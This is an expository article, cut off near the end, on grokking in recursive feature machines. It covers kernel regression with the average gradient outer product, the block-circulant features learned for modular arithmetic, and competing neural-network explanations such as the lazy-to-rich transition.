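# Grokking in recursive feature machines, and what it says about sudden generalization

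## Grokking, kernel machines and the recursive feature machine

Grokking is a sudden, late improvement in a machine-learning model's accuracy on data held out from training. The model soon answers every training example correctly but still gets the held-out test examples wrong. As training continues, nothing visible improves for a long time, and then test accuracy climbs to nearly 100% within a short stretch. This is unusual because a model that fits its training data perfectly and fails on everything else has normally just memorised the examples, and more training rarely helps.

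Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, on tables of arithmetic. It had two layers and about 400,000 parameters. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, with half of all the equations in the training set. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 optimization steps. Accuracy on the held-out equations barely rose before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. The loss on those equations, a graded measure of error, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell. Power and colleagues ran this example without weight decay, a training penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights, to show how late generalization can begin. On another of their tasks, weight decay more than halved the data the network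 needed compared with most other adjustments.

The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. When the task was composing permutations of five objects and the training set held 25 to 30% of the equations, removing a further 1% lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50% but hardly changed the time to fit the training data. With much larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rise more or less together.

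*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) formally defines grokking as a large gap between the time when training accuracy becomes nearly perfect and the time when test accuracy does, so a high final test accuracy is not enough. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) distinguishes between fitting the training data, learning a useful feature, and reaching high test accuracy. A pair of accuracy curves can fail to distinguish these events, and similar curves can have different causes. Below, "grokking" means the extreme form, in which test accuracy stays near zero after the model has fitted its training data perfectly and then rises quickly to near 100%.

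Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps that each aim to lower the training error. Many proposed explanations of grokking involve some part of this procedure, such as the size of the weights or the behaviour of the optimizer. Finding grokking in other kinds of model would suggest that it doesn't require a neural network or gradient descent. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reported delayed generalization in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which are probabilistic relatives of the kernel machines described below. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) then reported grokking on the original arithmetic tasks in a recursive feature machine, which has no neurons and does not use gradient descent. Whether this result settles the question depends on how the machine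 learns.

### A table with missing cells

Modular arithmetic is arithmetic on a clock face. Modulo 3 the only numbers are 0, 1 and 2, and counting past 2 leads back to 0, so 1 + 2 = 0. For a modulus p, the answers to a + b fill a table with p rows and p columns, which mathematicians call a Cayley table. For p = 3, with the cell for 1 + 2 left blank, it looks like this:

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
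| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | ? |
| **2** | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The learning task is to fill in the missing cells of the table. An experimenter trains the model on a random share of the cells, called the training fraction, and tests it on the rest. At p = 61, the modulus in most of the experiments by Mallinar and colleagues, the table has 3,721 cells, or 3,660 for division because b cannot be 0. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku, which is a good comparison because the digits in a Sudoku are also symbols whose size does not matter.

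The encoding of the inputs makes sure of that. One-hot encoding replaces the number i with a vector of p entries, all of them 0 except for a 1 in position i, counting from 0. The input is the vector for a followed by the vector for b, so it has 2p entries, and the label is the one-hot vector of the answer. The equation 1 + 2 = 0 modulo 3 becomes

$$\text{input: } (\underbrace{0\;1\;0}_{a=1}\;\underbrace{0\;0\;1}_{b=2}), \qquad \text{label: } (\underbrace{1\;0\;0}_{\text{answer }0}).$$

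Any two different numbers are now equally far apart. When p = 61, for example, 1 is as far from 2 as it is from 60. The input contains no information about the numbers' order or that they run in a circle. The model returns p scores, one for each possible answer, and predicts the answer with the highest score.

This is an unusual learning problem. Most statistical tasks have a smooth target, meaning that similar inputs have similar answers, so a method that copies the nearest training examples will succeed given enough of them. The blanks in an arithmetic table can be filled in many ways that agree with every training cell, and Mallinar and colleagues stress that no similarly simple principle identifies the right one.

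### Predicting by similarity

A kernel machine keeps its training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and scores a new input x by a weighted sum of its similarities to them:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, k(x, x_i).$$

The kernel k is a formula for the similarity of two inputs. Here, each coefficient $\alpha_i$ is a row of p numbers, one for each possible answer.

Pasternak (2025), in *K-Inverse-RFM*, motivates the construction from ordinary linear regression. A linear fit to the inputs alone cannot capture a curved relation, but it can if we add the products of pairs of input entries as extra columns. There may be a great many of these products, and the kernel $k(x,z) = (x^\top z)^2$ gives the same result as a regression on all of them without writing them out. For one-hot pairs, the product of entry a in the first half and entry b in the second half equals 1 for the cell (a, b) and 0 for every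 other cell in the table. Each training example therefore has its own column, so the machine can fit any labels, including random ones.

To find the coefficients, let K be the n-by-n matrix of similarities between training inputs and Y the n-by-p matrix of labels. Kernel ridge regression solves $(K + \lambda I)\alpha = Y$, where the ridge λ is a penalty that gives up some accuracy on the training data in return for smaller coefficients. Ridgeless regression sets λ to zero:

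$$\alpha = K^{-1} Y.$$

The resulting predictor comes from solving one linear system rather than from gradual optimization, and it reproduces every training label up to rounding error.

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, reserve the term "kernel method" for algorithms whose kernel does not depend on the data, and they prove that a broad class of these cannot learn modular addition unless the training set holds at least a constant fraction of the table. A recursive feature machine falls outside their definition, because its kernel changes as it learns. It compares inputs through a feature matrix M, symmetric and of size 2p by 2p. Mallinar and colleagues use two kernels of this kind:

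$$k_{\text{quad}}(x,z;M) = (x^\top M z)^2, \qquad k_{\text{Gauss}}(x,z;M) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-z)^\top M (x-z)}{L}\right).$$

The bandwidth L sets how fast similarity falls off with distance, and they fix it at 2.5. When M is the identity matrix, these are the textbook quadratic and Gaussian kernels. Using any other M is equivalent to replacing each input x with $M^{1/2}x$ and then applying the textbook kernel. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) uses this equivalence to analyse a single update of M. Multiplying by $M^{1/2}$ stretches inputs along directions in which M is large, so differences there count for more, and shrinks them along directions in which M is small, so differences there count for little.

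### The average gradient outer product

To choose M, the algorithm measures which changes to the input would move the output most. Let J(x) be the Jacobian of the predictor at x, that is, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input entry, with one row per output. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i)^\top J(x_i).$$

The AGOP, written G, is a square matrix with one row and one column for each input entry. Pasternak explains that a diagonal entry is the average squared response of the output to one input entry, which is a fair measure of that input entry's importance. An off-diagonal entry records how alike the responses to two different input entries are. If an input entry has no effect on the output, its row and column in G are zero, so multiplying the inputs by G erases it. In their conference slides, Mallinar, Beaglehole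 and colleagues (2025) credit the idea to a 1989 paper by Härdle and Stoker and describe the AGOP as a supervised version of principal component analysis. The AGOP finds the directions that matter most to the output, whereas principal component analysis finds those in which the inputs vary most.

The AGOP can show which parts of an image a network relies on. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces, and it was right on 90.79% of test images. The diagonal of its AGOP was largest around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with those of a single person lowered accuracy by only 3.66%, while doing the same with the eyes lowered it by 27.22%, to slightly better than chance.

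In that work they also proposed the neural feature ansatz, the conjecture that a trained layer with weight matrix $W$ has a neural feature matrix $W^\top W$ proportional to the AGOP at that layer's input. The match is approximate in practice, with a median correlation above 0.85 across 121 small classification tasks. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) proposes a different relation to replace it. Mallinar and colleagues use a later form of the conjecture, in which the neural feature matrix is proportional to a power of the AGOP, and set that power to one half.

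### The loop

If networks learn features through the AGOP, then any differentiable predictor can use the same mechanism, including a kernel machine, which cannot learn features on its own. Radhakrishnan and colleagues developed the recursive feature machine (RFM) from this reasoning. The version used for modular arithmetic works as follows.

1. Set M to the identity matrix, so that all input entries count equally.
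2. Compute the similarities K between training inputs with the current M, and solve $\alpha = K^{-1}Y$.
3. Compute the Jacobian of the fitted predictor at every training input, and average the products to get the AGOP, G.
4. Replace M with the matrix square root $G^{1/2}$, discard the coefficients, and go back to step 2.

The original version set M to G itself. Mallinar and colleagues use the square root of G in all their experiments, and Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, describe the square root as the common choice. A kernel with matrix M acts on inputs multiplied by $M^{1/2}$, so with this choice step 4 effectively multiplies every input by the fourth root of the AGOP.

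The "gradient" in the name refers to derivatives with respect to the inputs, which the algorithm evaluates once per round. The algorithm does not adjust weights in small steps to reduce a loss. Each round carries over only M from the previous one and fits the training data exactly, so training accuracy is perfect from the first round. Any later change in the answers on test cells must therefore come from changes in M. Plots of RFM grokking show rounds on the horizontal axis, typically a few dozen, while plots for networks show thousands of optimization steps.

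For the quadratic kernel the whole loop reduces to matrix multiplication. Write $\alpha_{ic}$ for the coefficient of training example i for answer c. The score for answer c is

$$f_c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ic}\,(x^\top M x_i)^2 = x^\top B_c\, x, \qquad B_c = M\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ic}\, x_i x_i^\top\Big) M.$$

Since $B_c$ is symmetric, the gradient of this score is $2B_c x$. One row of the Jacobian is the transpose of that gradient, and summing over the p answers gives

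$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c=0}^{p-1} 4\,B_c\, x_i x_i^\top B_c .$$

Each of the p answers has its own matrix $B_c$, but they all contribute to a single G and share one feature matrix in the next round.

### Why the first round does worse than guessing

In the first round M is the identity, and the similarity of two cells depends only on how many digits they share. One-hot vectors for two different numbers disagree in exactly two entries, so every mismatched digit adds 2 to the squared distance. With the Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 2.5 there are just three possible values:

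| Digits in common | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0 | 1 |
| one | 2 | $e^{-0.8} = 0.449$ |
| none | 4 | $e^{-1.6} = 0.202$ |

The nearest training examples to a test cell (a, b) in the addition table are the ones in its row, which share a, and the ones in its column, which share b. Changing only one digit always changes the sum, so none of these neighbours has the right label for (a, b). The training cells that do have the right label share no digit with (a, b), so their similarity to it is 0.202, the same as that of any unrelated cell in the table.

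Ridgeless regression does more than add up similarities, since solving for the coefficients corrects for overlap between training examples and can make some coefficients negative. The correction does not help, and a little algebra shows why. With q = 0.449, the similarity of two cells equals $q^2$, plus $q(1-q)$ for each shared digit, plus a further $(1-q)^2$ if the cells are identical. A test cell is identical to no training cell, so its score for answer c comes down to

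$$f_c(a,b) = 0.202\,S_c + 0.247\,(R_{c,a} + T_{c,b}).$$

Here $S_c$ is the sum of all coefficients for answer c, $R_{c,a}$ is the sum over training cells in row a, and $T_{c,b}$ is the sum over training cells in column b. The score is a row total plus a column total, with no term for the particular cell. Each answer occurs once in every row and once in every column, so the test cell is the only place the correct answer occurs in either row a or column b. The test cell is not in the training set, so no training example with the correct label contributes to either total.

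At p = 61 with half the table in the training set, about 15 of the 60 wrong answers have a training example in both the row and the column of a given test cell, about 30 have one in only the row or only the column, and about 15 have none in either. The correct answer never has one in either, so a wrong answer gets the highest score in practically every case.

The 3-by-3 table is small enough to calculate the scores for its blank cell, 1 + 2, exactly. After training on the other eight cells, the correct answer, 0, scores −0.19, while the wrong answers, 1 and 2, each score 0.52. The correct answer still scores lowest with more data. At p = 61, with 3,720 cells for training and one held out, the correct answer scores −0.016 in the first round and each of the sixty wrong answers scores 0.017.

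This machine starts out less accurate than random guessing, which would be right once in 61 tries, or 1.6% of the time. The calculation predicts the near-zero accuracy that Mallinar and colleagues measured in the first rounds. Accounts of grokking often put the starting point at chance level; Tomàs and colleagues, for instance, describe it as no better than guessing. The quadratic kernel also starts below chance. With M equal to the identity, its similarities are 4, 1 and 0, the square of the number of shared digits, so training cells that share no digit with the test cell contribute nothing to its score. The argument also holds for subtraction, and for multiplication and division when neither number is 0, because changing one digit always changes the answer there too.

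### Circulant matrices and the Fourier transform

The feature matrix divides into four p-by-p blocks. The two diagonal blocks relate a to itself and b to itself, while the two off-diagonal blocks relate a to b. In the identity matrix, the off-diagonal blocks are zero. Mallinar and colleagues found that these blocks become circulant matrices once an RFM has learned modular addition.

A circulant matrix is one in which each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. A Hankel matrix, in the wrapped form that matters here, shifts each row to the left instead. For p = 3 and a first row of $(c_0, c_1, c_2)$ they are

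$$C = \begin{pmatrix} c_0 & c_1 & c_2 \\ c_2 & c_0 & c_1 \\ c_1 & c_2 & c_0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} c_0 & c_1 & c_2 \\ c_1 & c_2 & c_0 \\ c_2 & c_0 & c_1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry of the circulant matrix C in row i and column j depends only on j − i modulo p, so C is constant along its wrapped diagonals. The corresponding entry of the Hankel matrix H depends only on i + j modulo p, so H is constant along its wrapped anti-diagonals. The table for a + b modulo p is a Hankel matrix, and the table for a − b is circulant. Following Mallinar and colleagues, we call matrices made of blocks of either form "block-circulant" unless the difference matters.

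Circulant matrices have a close tie to the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of p numbers as a combination of p waves of different frequencies. Let $\omega = e^{-2\pi i/p}$, a complex number whose p-th power is 1. The transform is multiplication by the matrix F with entries

$$F_{jk} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}\,\omega^{jk}, \qquad j,k = 0,\dots,p-1.$$

Column k of F is a wave that goes round the circle k times in p steps. Shifting such a wave by one place only multiplies it by a constant, and a circulant matrix is a weighted sum of shifts, so it too can do no more than rescale the wave. In other words, the Fourier transform diagonalizes every circulant matrix:

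$$C = F D \bar{F}^\top,$$

where D is a diagonal matrix that holds $\sqrt{p}$ times the transform of the first row of C, and the bar denotes complex conjugation. All circulant matrices of a given size share the same waves, and they differ only in the p scaling factors. A Hankel matrix does nearly the same thing, except that it sends each wave to a multiple of its complex conjugate.

The transform also restores the arithmetic relations between numbers, which one-hot encoding removes. The one-hot vector of the number a becomes the list $1, \omega^{a}, \omega^{2a}, \dots, \omega^{(p-1)a}$, divided by $\sqrt{p}$. Each entry is a point on a circle, and adding b to a multiplies the entry at frequency k by $\omega^{kb}$, which rotates it around the circle. Because $\omega^p = 1$, sums wrap around at p automatically. Mallinar and colleagues argue that a kernel with circulant blocks in its feature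 matrix in effect works with these transformed inputs, and they conjecture that this is how an RFM can fill in a table from a fraction of its cells.

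## The case that feature learning alone produces the sudden jump

Mallinar, Beaglehole, Zhu, Radhakrishnan, Pandit and Belkin take the strongest position on what causes grokking, writing in their published abstract that the transition is "completely determined by feature learning". They propose that the model's features, meaning the directions along which it compares inputs, improve gradually from early on, and that test accuracy jumps once the features are good enough to fill in the table. In their account, the jump doesn't depend on the training loss, or on the weights and optimizer that a neural network would have. If they are right, a theory of grokking that relies on weights or optimizers can at best describe how it happens in one kind of model.

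### Thirty rounds at zero training loss

The main experiment covers addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. Mallinar and colleagues trained RFMs with both the quadratic and the Gaussian kernel, and their round-by-round curves for all four operations come from 30 rounds with the quadratic kernel. Training loss was numerically zero and training accuracy was 100% in every round, as ridgeless regression guarantees. For about the first eight rounds, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss was large and almost constant. Then test loss dropped sharply and test accuracy rose to 100%. In a separate run on addition modulo 59, test loss began to fall around round 10, and test accuracy reached 100% a few rounds later.

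In these runs, the test loss was as flat as the accuracy. This matters because Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that sudden jumps in ability may be a "mirage". Accuracy gives no credit for a near miss, so a model that improves steadily can seem to improve all at once. A graded measure such as the loss should show the steady improvement.

The loss could still hide progress. It averages the squared error over 61 scores for each test cell, one of which should be 1 and the rest 0. The correct score might have been rising all along while errors in the other sixty kept the average flat. Mallinar and colleagues checked this by plotting the loss on the correct score alone. It closely followed the total loss, with the same flat stretch and sharp fall.

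The feature matrix did change during those early rounds. In the run modulo 59, stripes appeared in it well before the test loss moved. In the runs modulo 61, two numerical measures of its structure improved gradually while the loss was still flat.

### The matrix that the machine learns

For addition and subtraction, Mallinar and colleagues describe the feature matrix in the final round as

$$M^* = \begin{pmatrix} A & C^\top \\ C & A \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = c_1 I + c_2 \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

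Here I is the identity matrix, $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ is the matrix with 1 in every position, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Each diagonal block A has one value along its diagonal and another everywhere else, so it treats all pairs of different numbers alike, as the original one-hot encoding did. Everything the machine has learned about arithmetic is in the off-diagonal block C, which is circulant and not symmetric.

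A short calculation shows why such a matrix helps with addition. Write $\gamma_d$ for the value of C along the wrapped diagonal on which the column number minus the row number equals d. Take two cells (a, b) and (a′, b′) that share no digit, and let x and z be their encodings. Then

$$x^\top M^* z = 2c_2 + \gamma_{a-b'} + \gamma_{a'-b}.$$

The two subscripts are equal exactly when a + b = a′ + b′, that is, when the two cells have the same answer. The quadratic kernel squares this expression, and the average square is highest when the two γ terms are always equal, because large values then add to large values. If C has random entries, (a, b) is on average more similar to cells with the same answer than to cells with a different answer, by about twice the variance of the entries. The exponential in the Gaussian kernel has a similar effect.

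In the first round, a training cell with the correct answer was no more similar to the test cell than any other cell that shared no digit with it. With C in place, cells with the correct answer are on average the most similar in that group. This removes the obstacle that made the first round worse than guessing, but it does not prove that regression will give the right answer from a fraction of the table.

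The same formula explains why C must not be constant or symmetric. A constant C has zero variance, so it gives no advantage to cells with the same answer. If C is symmetric, then $\gamma_d = \gamma_{-d}$, so the two terms also agree whenever a − b = b′ − a′. Many cells would then have high kernel similarity for a reason unrelated to their sums. For subtraction, a Hankel block replaces the circulant one, because a + b′ = a′ + b exactly when a − b = a′ − b′.

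A much smaller set of features would also have been enough. Mallinar and colleagues describe a solution that places each number k on a circle at the angle 2πk/p. Each point has two coordinates, so a pair of numbers takes four. Multiplying the points as complex numbers adds their angles, and the answer is the number whose point lies closest to the product. The AGOP of this solution has rank 4, so only four directions in the 2p-dimensional input space affect the output. Researchers often explain feature learning as the discovery of a few such directions, and linear RFMs can provably complete low-rank tables. On modular arithmetic, however, neither the RFM nor the neural networks that Mallinar and colleagues trained learned the rank-4 solution, and the AGOPs of both had full rank.

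### Multiplication and the discrete logarithm

The feature matrices for multiplication and division have no obvious pattern beyond their block structure. The stripes appear only after the rows and columns are reordered.

The new order comes from a fact about prime moduli: some number g, called a generator, has powers that run through all the nonzero numbers. Modulo 5 the number 2 is a generator, since

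$$2^1 = 2, \quad 2^2 = 4, \quad 2^3 = 8 = 3, \quad 2^4 = 16 = 1 .$$

The exponent is the discrete logarithm of the number. For example, the discrete logarithm of 3 is 3, and that of 4 is 2. As with ordinary logarithms, multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. For 2 × 3, the exponents 1 and 3 add to 4, and $2^4 = 1$ modulo 5, which matches 2 × 3 = 6 = 1 modulo 5. The exponents wrap around at p − 1, which is 4 here, so multiplication modulo 5 becomes addition modulo 4.

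The multiplication table modulo 5 shows the effect. On the left, the rows and columns follow the usual order 1, 2, 3, 4. On the right, they follow the powers of 2, which gives the order 2, 4, 3, 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&2&3&4\\ 2&4&1&3\\ 3&1&4&2\\ 4&3&2&1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \begin{pmatrix} 4&3&1&2\\ 3&1&2&4\\ 1&2&4&3\\ 2&4&3&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row on the right is the row above it shifted one place to the left, so the reordered table is a Hankel matrix.

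Mallinar and colleagues reorder the off-diagonal blocks of the feature matrix in the same way, moving the entry in row $g^i$ and column $g^j$ to row i and column j. Modulo 5 with g = 2, for example, the entry in row 2 and column 3 moves to row 1 and column 3. The row and column for 0 stay in place, since 0 is not a power of g and their entries are zero. With p = 61 and g = 2, the reordered blocks show the same circulant stripes as in addition.

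There is in effect only one ordering to try, and number theory determines it in advance. At p = 61 there are 16 generators, but Mallinar and colleagues prove that a block that is circulant in the order given by one generator is circulant in the order given by every other. The stripes are therefore not the product of a search through many orderings, which might turn up stripes in any matrix.

An RFM does not need the reordering. It starts from the identity matrix and one-hot inputs, so renaming the numbers only renames the rows and columns of everything it computes. Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 61 is therefore the same problem for an RFM as addition modulo 60. Subtraction is addition with b renamed −b, and division is multiplication with b renamed to its inverse. Apart from the cells that contain a zero, the four operations amount to two problems, which differ only in the length of the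 cycle. Success on all four is a good check on the method, but the four results are not independent evidence.

### Supplying the features directly

If block-circulant features are what the RFM lacks in its early rounds, a kernel machine that has them from the start should not need any rounds. Mallinar and colleagues tested this with a hand-built matrix of the form $M^*$. They drew each entry in the first column of C uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then shifted that column to fill in the others. For the diagonal blocks they set $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = -1/p$. They multiplied each one-hot input by the fourth root of this matrix and fitted an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine to the results, with no AGOP and no iteration. For multiplication, they arranged the random circulant by the discrete logarithm.

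Mallinar and colleagues report in their conference talk that standard kernels on the plain inputs do not generalize on this task, but that a kernel machine with random circulant features generalized after a single fit. In a comparison over a range of training fractions, this machine outperformed the Gaussian RFM on addition and multiplication modulo 61. Random Hankel features worked similarly.

This is the best evidence that the structure of the features causes the generalization rather than merely accompanying it. The regression step was the same and only the inputs differed. The entries of C were random, so their particular values cannot have encoded the answer. The symmetry of the matrix was enough, as the calculation above suggests. That symmetry is a large hint, however, because it contains the circular order of the numbers, which one-hot encoding removes. The experiment shows that a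 kernel machine can use this order when given it, but not how an RFM finds it from a fraction of the table.

Pasternak obtained similar evidence from cases in which the RFM fails. He gave wrong labels to between 2% and 32% of the training examples at p = 61. Neural networks kept their test accuracy above 80%, but the RFM's accuracy collapsed, and at 32% noise it was 68 percentage points behind. To test whether the fault was in the features or in the regression, which fits the wrong labels exactly, Pasternak gave kernel machines better features. A kernel machine with random circulant features did far better than the RFM on the same noisy labels. One that used first-layer features from a network trained at 16% noise was almost perfectly accurate at every noise level, and did better than the network itself. When he drew the training cells with replacement, so that some were repeated, the RFM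 again did badly and random circulant features again recovered much of the loss.

He also found an exception to this pattern when he replaced the one-hot code with a more compact one, which represents each number by its remainders after division by several small numbers, such as 3, 5 and 7. Both the RFM and the network struggled with multiplication in this code. A kernel machine with the network's first-layer features did consistently worse than the network, so something beyond those features contributed to the network's performance.

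Mallinar and colleagues describe a further experiment as enforcing circulant structure throughout the rounds, and report that it accelerates grokking. They ran a Gaussian RFM on addition modulo 97 in the normal way and saved the feature matrix from each round. In a copy of each matrix, they rescaled the rows and columns, replaced the diagonal blocks with $I - \frac{1}{p}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, and rebuilt the off-diagonal block as an exact circulant from its first column. They then fitted a new kernel machine with each corrected matrix. The test loss was lower than that of the ordinary RFM, and the accuracy jumped in an earlier round.

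In each round, the experiment compared two predictors, one using the matrix as learned and one using a corrected version. The corrected matrices never went back into the loop, so the experiment did not make the RFM learn faster. The gain from correction may mean that the early matrices already contained usable structure obscured by noise. Some of it may also come from the imposed symmetry, since a random circulant works too. A control that built the circulant from a random column of the same size would help separate these two effects.

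### Two tasks in one machine

A model that learns several skills might acquire them at different times. Mallinar and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training one Gaussian RFM on both x + y and x² + y² modulo 61, with a training fraction of 80% for each. They added one entry to the input to indicate the task. The two tasks shared 61 outputs and a single feature matrix.

Test accuracy rose in two jumps, and the loss fell in two steps. Splitting the loss by task showed that each step corresponded to one of the tasks. The appendix text and its figure caption number the tasks in opposite orders, so it is unclear which task the machine learned first.

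In this run, both tasks went through the same rounds of the same algorithm, with zero training loss throughout, so neither the number of rounds nor the training loss can by itself determine when a jump happens. The timing must also depend on the task and on how soon the shared matrix becomes useful for it. Mallinar and colleagues suggest that skills in broader domains such as language might likewise appear at different times, but they present the run only as an illustration.

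### Attempts to repeat the result

As of October 2026, no group without ties to the original team appears to have published a replication. Pasternak reproduced the RFM's jump on addition and multiplication modulo 61, but Belkin supervised his master's thesis and Mallinar guided much of the work. Mallinar and Belkin also co-wrote the follow-up by Tomàs and colleagues, which uses the same two kernels and bandwidth because the earlier work had found that these settings produce grokking. *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, which also shares authors with the original paper, changes the algorithm by replacing the AGOP in the loop with a different matrix and averaging successive matrices. The averaging makes the procedure more stable, which helps on modular arithmetic.

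Other researchers have mostly cited the result or used RFMs for other purposes. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, modified the RFM to make it more robust on tabular data, but used a transformer for their modular arithmetic. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) accepts that the RFM shows grokking can occur without a neural architecture, and leaves open how to reconcile this with its own account. It also credits Mallinar and colleagues with proving that RFMs learn block-circulant features. Their theorem is narrower than that, because it concerns hand-built matrices, a separate one for each answer, and a machine trained on the whole table. The evidence that RFMs learn such features from part of the table is experimental.

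No outside group has replicated the basic result, which is a gap in the evidence but probably not a reason to doubt the result. The code is public, the regression runs on an ordinary CPU, and several students and co-authors have worked with the same set-up. An independent group would add most by varying what the original team kept fixed, such as the bandwidth, the one-hot encoding and the square root in the update.

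### From one machine to a general claim

The RFM's training loss is zero before, during and after the jump, so a fall in that loss cannot be the cause. Only the feature matrix carries over from one round to the next. A kernel machine whose matrix stays at the identity does not generalize, while one with a random block-circulant matrix generalizes immediately. The RFM's matrix moves towards the block-circulant form before its test accuracy rises. The change in the matrix therefore produces the jump. Grokking does not require neurons or gradient descent on weights, since an RFM has neither.

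Mallinar and colleagues also argue against theories that attribute grokking to the size of a network's weights, or to competition between a memorizing mechanism and a more efficient general one. In their view, these theories cannot be general explanations, because the RFM has no such weights or competing mechanisms. They make a similar objection to the theory that networks grok when they pass from a lazy regime, in which they behave like a fixed kernel machine, to a rich one, in which their features change. An RFM's features change from the first round, so its delay in generalizing can't be a period without feature learning.

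The RFM is a counterexample to the claim that all grokking requires a neural network or gradient descent. Anyone defending that claim has to argue either that the RFM's jump is a different phenomenon or that its loop is a form of gradient descent. One clear case is enough to put that burden on them, even if it comes from a single family of tasks.

The claim that feature learning "completely" determines the transition is harder to assess, because for an RFM much of it is true by construction. Only the feature matrix changes between rounds, so any change in test accuracy must come from feature learning. This would be equally true if accuracy rose steadily by 3 points a round. Beyond this, the experiments show that the matrix becomes block-circulant, that this structure is enough for generalization, and that accuracy stays flat and then jumps while the matrix changes gradually.

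Mallinar and colleagues leave two questions open. The first is why repeated use of the AGOP leads to circulant blocks when the machine is trained on only part of the table. They offer no proof of this. The second is why a gradual change in the matrix changes the loss so abruptly. Accuracy could jump because the machine predicts the answer with the highest score, and a small change in scores can change which answer that is. This cannot explain a flat loss, however.

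Applying the conclusion to neural networks requires further argument, because two systems can show the same curve for different reasons. In a network, the features, the weights and the training loss all change together. Mallinar and colleagues point out that a network needs a non-zero training loss to learn at all, so nobody can hold its loss at zero and watch the features develop, as they did with the RFM.

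A recent experiment comes close to that separation. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, using updates of fixed length, however small the gradient. They made 20 runs and examined a window chosen in advance, from update 4,500 to update 12,000. Within the window, every run classified all training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%, yet accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to above 90%. They also fitted a new output layer to the hidden features at various points, using only the training pairs. With the new layer, held-out accuracy reached 90% more than 3,000 updates earlier than with the original one.

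So a network's features can also improve while its training loss is nearly flat, and they can be good enough for generalization long before the output layer uses them. Part of the delay in these networks came from this lag. An RFM has no such lag because it refits its predictor from scratch in every round, so it uses its current features immediately. The networks were also trained with weight decay and gradient-based updates throughout, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the training procedure.

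## The case that the delay comes from how neural networks are trained

Most explanations of grokking concern gradient descent on the weights of a neural network. They all assume that many settings of the weights fit the same training set, and that training reaches one that generalizes badly long before it reaches one that generalizes well. Researchers disagree about what separates these solutions and what moves the network from one to the other. Their explanations also imply how long the move should take, so researchers can test them by changing the initial weights, the output scale or the weight decay.

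### From a fixed kernel to learned features

Near its starting point, a network's output is approximately linear in its weights. With w for the weights and $w_0$ for their initial values,

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

In the lazy regime, the gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ acts as a fixed list of features of x, and training only sets how much each feature counts. The network then behaves like a kernel machine whose similarity formula is the neural tangent kernel, $K(x,x') = \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot\nabla_w f(w_0,x')$. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough to change the gradients, and therefore the kernel. These gradients are with respect to the weights, whereas the AGOP uses derivatives with respect to the inputs.

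Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a grokking network starts in the lazy regime and enters the rich regime late. It first moves toward the solution that regression with its initial tangent kernel would give. If that kernel suits the task badly, the training loss falls but the test loss doesn't. The test loss falls later, when the features adapt. They expect this delay when the initial kernel matches the labels poorly, the network starts in the lazy regime, and the training set is large enough for the network to generalize but too small for it to do so immediately.

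Their main example is a regression problem simple enough to analyse. The target is the quadratic function $y(x) = \frac{1}{2}(\beta_\star\cdot x)^2$ of an input with D entries, and the network is

$$f(w,x) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(w_i\cdot x), \qquad \phi(h) = h + \frac{\epsilon}{2}h^2 .$$

The initial tangent kernel strongly favours linear functions, with an eigenvalue of 1/D against $2\epsilon/D^2$ for quadratic ones. Regression with this kernel therefore needs about $D^2/(2\epsilon)$ examples to learn the target. A network that turns its hidden weights towards $\beta_\star$ can learn it from a number of examples closer to D. For D = 100 and ε = 0.5, kernel regression needs about 10,000 examples, while the network needs on the order of a hundred. With a training set between those sizes, the network has to learn features to generalize, and it groks if it learns them late.

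The factor α controls how long the delay lasts. When α is large, a tiny change in the weights moves the output enough to fit the labels, so the features hardly change. Raising α steadily lengthened the gap between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, and a small α removed the gap. Changing α also eliminated grokking on modular arithmetic, both in a two-layer network and in a one-layer transformer. Kumar and colleagues judge grokking by the loss and do not require a perfect fit before the delay begins, so some of their cases are less extreme than a long stretch at zero test accuracy.

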